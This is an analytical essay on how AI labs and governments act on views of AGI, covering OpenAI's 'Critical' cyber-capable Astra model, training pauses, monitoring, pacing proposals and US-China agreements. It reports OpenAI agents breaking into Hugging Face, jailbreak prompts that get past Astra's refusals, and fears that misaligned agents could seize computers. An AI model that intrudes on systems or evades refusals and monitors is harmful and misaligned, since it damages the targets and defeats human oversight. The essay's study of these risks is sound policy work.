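OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) supports the Critical label with specific findings. The model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them so that merely opening a file let it run commands on the computer. It also found a way to gain full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better than its predecessor on that test too, and it used two flaws that nobody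 had reported.

The threshold led directly to the first decision. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had reached its conclusion the night before and was already pausing work. OpenAI needed only enough evidence that it could no longer rule out Astra being Critical, rather than proof that it was.

The two-week training pause had a different cause. OpenAI began it after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and used the time to isolate its training systems better and extend its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work uses. The company also expects staff to stop the work if a monitor finds a likely breach of an important security boundary and they can't establish within 30 minutes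 that it is a false alarm.

Thresholds like this are clearer than AGI, and each one comes with a response. But OpenAI writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. Declaring Astra Critical did not stop OpenAI from releasing it two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company has broadly deployed. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

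Those safeguards are also imperfect. In tests with prompts designed to get around its rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten different attempts and each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would get past the refusals would be

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors accounts that look risky. Still, this shows why the company did not rely on refusals alone.

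A threshold can also be in the wrong place. The Hugging Face attack came from systems below OpenAI's Critical level, since Astra, the first model OpenAI put at that level, played no part in it. OpenAI concluded that it needed to go beyond its current framework and check more closely how models behave during training, as well as what they can do.

### A pause or a lasting change of pace

Some researchers want developers to pause when a test reveals a sufficiently dangerous ability. *Coordinated Pausing* describes such a scheme and cites a survey of 51 experts, 93% of whom agreed that laboratories should pause in that case. The best-known call for a pause, a 2023 open letter, asked developers to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, regardless of test results.

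In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because AI systems were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying those systems to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now wants companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI has begun to speed up AI research and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

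Pacing, in his sense, doesn't mean that companies stop training models. They would take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. He proposes three steps:

- Companies give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
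- The United States and its allies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

The choice between a single pause and pacing depends partly on how many dangerous changes lie ahead. Suppose a more dangerous level of AI arrives every six months, and people need nine months to prepare for each level but can't start until they have the previous one to study. A single six-month pause would give them twelve months to prepare for the next level, but only six for each one after that. Spacing the levels nine months apart would give them enough time for every level. If only the next level mattered, the pause would be enough, and by the fourth new level it would have delayed AI by six months in total, compared with twelve for pacing.

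Pacing also need not be slow by ordinary standards. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by Zvi, quotes the researcher Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not fitting a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles per hour. Zvi thinks most people who signed a recent letter in favour of pacing want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents do, but the opponents don't expect an intelligence explosion. If so, some of the dispute is about whether such an explosion is possible, and the two groups might accept similar speeds.

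In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei describes the present as an especially treacherous stretch, so his proposal for pacing AI doesn't show that he expects an endless series of transformations. He says that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He wants a law that requires risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing more generally. OpenAI had already raised a similar trigger in *AI progress and recommendations*, when it asked whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement.

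Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* explains how the proposed slowdown goes beyond Anthropic's own policy, which adds safeguards when a model reaches a given threshold but doesn't manage the industry's speed. Altman backed the call and promised to admit evaluators. Musk agreed with Amodei but said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about the hidden progress inside companies that Cotra fears.

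The first step has been harder than it sounded. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. In December, Zvi wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it was good that the companies were letting evaluators in, but that they were not showing them everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets.

### Racing to a finish line or spreading the technology

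In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It described AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive domain and surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. That is a much higher standard than matching a typical person. The recommendation makes the most sense if the first country to build such a system gains a decisive strategic advantage, because coming second would then be a disaster and a government could justify spending almost anything to avoid it.

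The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan also uses the language of a race and compares it with the space race, but it aims for a different prize, the largest network of companies, products and users. According to the plan, the country with this network will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The plan also identifies slow adoption by large, established organisations as a bottleneck. Much of it concerns diffusion, though its title, *Winning the Race*, doesn't indicate this.

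In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain lasting economic power from a general technology more by spreading it through many industries than by being first to develop it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States trained large numbers of engineers who could put new machines to use across the economy, and it pulled ahead. *AGI is not a milestone* applies this argument to AI. Kapoor and Narayanan think the real American advantage is that China lags well behind in digitisation, cloud computing and workforce training.

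China's "AI Plus" policy, which its State Council set out in August 2025, aims to close that kind of gap. It calls for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption in key areas by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The targets measure adoption rather than benefit, so an official could help meet them by installing software that employees rarely open. China is also trying to build leading models and its own advanced chips, so the policy doesn't show that the government has given up on being first.

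A simple example shows how the two strategies differ. One country reaches AGI now but needs 20 years to spread it through its economy. Another gets there a year later but needs only 12 because it has better training programmes, so it finishes seven years earlier. But if a year's lead is enough for the first country to disable its rival's weapons, the second country's faster adoption won't help. Racing is therefore worth considering only if AGI has large military effects soon after it arrives, or if an intelligence explosion makes a small lead grow quickly.

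Pacing AI development is hard to combine with a race, though people disagree about how hard. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China and prevent the theft and copying of American models, so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake the United States. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the United States could begin with domestic rules and then seek an international agreement. It argues that domestic rules would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to exploit.

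Neither government welcomed the idea at first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called Amodei's essay an attempt to hold China back and preserve American dominance. China's reaction is understandable, because Amodei was asking China to cooperate on safety while asking his own government to restrict China's access to chips. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is pessimistic about restraint, especially between countries, but warns against ruling out an extraordinary effort, because political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world.

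### What governments and companies agreed in September 2026

Within weeks, the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI, but they gave it different names. After Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on 25 September, according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reports in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The American name refers to a future kind of AI, while the Chinese name covers any AI, from chatbots to weapons.

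The United States and China planned another exchange by November. They agreed to talk and to tell each other about incidents, but the announcements set no limit on what either may build. A hotline could still be valuable if, for example, an AI system attacked a Chinese power grid without anyone's orders, because American officials could quickly explain that they had not launched the attack.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit notes in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) that it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. As these reports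 describe it, the accord does not limit how fast a company can build superintelligence.

The accord may matter more as a starting point. An auditor who finds that a company has broken its own rules can embarrass it, and a later law could make the audits compulsory. In November Amodei said the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators, and he praised the hotline. But he also asked for legislation, arguing that nobody should fully trust large technology companies to regulate themselves. He wanted any federal law to set a minimum, so that states could go further in most areas.

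### What each view recommends and what it could cost

The four views give laboratories and governments different advice.

| View of AGI | What it recommends | What it costs if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The last problem people must solve | Put most of the effort into aligning the first very capable AI, and leave later problems to it | Later problems arrive before the AI can help, or the AI obeys people who don't want to solve them |
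| The start of a lasting order | Secure a good balance of power and good rules before AGI arrives | Countries take dangerous risks, or accept permanent rules too early, for an event that would not have settled anything |
| The first of several transformations | Build tests, institutions and speed limits that people can use repeatedly | People spread their efforts too thinly and mishandle the one change that mattered most |
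| Not a threshold | Spread useful AI, strengthen defences and act on specific evidence | A sudden change leaves too little time to respond |

The lasting-order view supports two nearly opposite policies. OpenAI's charter and the commission's report both treat AGI as a finish line. OpenAI promised to stop racing because it imagined that a careful rival might win, while the commission wanted the country to race harder because it was thinking about China. Which policy someone favors depends on whether they would trust their rival with AGI.

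Some mistakes are also easier to recover from than others. A government that prepares for several transformations and meets only one will have wasted some money, but trained officials and better cyber-defence would be useful anyway. A country that races because it expects a permanent winner may have a serious accident that it can't undo. Slowing down can also do permanent harm. If pacing delays a cure by a year, the people who die in that year won't benefit from the time it gains for everyone else. Amodei, who favours pacing, says his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later.

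If the view that AGI is not a threshold is wrong, a policy based on it would look right until just before it failed. Ten years of slow diffusion would be consistent both with slow diffusion forever and with an intelligence explosion in year eleven. A government that followed Kapoor and Narayanan's other advice but did not fund the early-warning systems they want would be taking a much larger risk than they recommend.

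### Which decisions depended on the view of AGI

When a company or government says its view of the future led to a decision, that is weak evidence of the view's influence if the organization would have wanted the same thing anyway. Decisions that make little sense without the view are stronger evidence.

The original AGI clause is the best example of the framing affecting a decision. OpenAI had a financial reason to limit Microsoft's rights, but it could have chosen a date or a sum of money as the limit. A licence that ends when machines reach AGI makes sense only to people who expect AGI to be a turning point. The commission's proposal also depended on treating AGI as an end point, although a commission can only advise. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 is a less clear example. The company now says it was practising for the sudden arrival of AGI, but its stated worry was misuse, which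 could justify the same caution on any view of AGI. It also had few products to sell in 2019, so it lost little by waiting.

Commercial interest explains the later changes at OpenAI at least as well as a new view of AGI does. Gradual release brings in customers. When OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause, OpenAI gained the right to sell through any cloud company, while Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue and secured payments through 2030. Both companies had reason to sign, whatever they believed about the future. The missing promise to help a rival also fits a wider pattern. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company dropped the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured as a for-profit business. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* describes the new principles as a justification for business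 decisions such as buying huge amounts of computing power.

Altman has given a different reason for playing down AGI. Euronews quotes him as writing that it has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only remedy is to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. This sounds more like a fear of lock-in than a belief that AGI is one point in a series. The call to share AI also suits his company, which sells it to as many people as possible.

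The call for pacing also has more than one explanation. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a share listing when Amodei published his essay. A coordinated slowdown could also protect the companies already in front, and Amodei himself says they could slow down without losing their commercial advantage. But embedded evaluators may expose the companies' secrets and embarrassing mistakes. How much access the companies give these evaluators will be better evidence of their motives than anything they say about AGI.

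American and Chinese AI policies are weak evidence of which view each country's leaders hold, because both governments have other reasons for them. The United States would want to lead in advanced chips and military technology even if nobody had thought of AGI, and China would want higher productivity as its working-age population shrinks.

Immediate profit is a weaker explanation for the costliest decisions of 2026. OpenAI has said it will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and it held back its largest training run and later GPT-6.1 Astra. After the Hugging Face attack, it also had to consider lawsuits, regulators and its reputation. It acted on measured cyber abilities and alignment failures, so a company with any of the four views could have made the same decisions.
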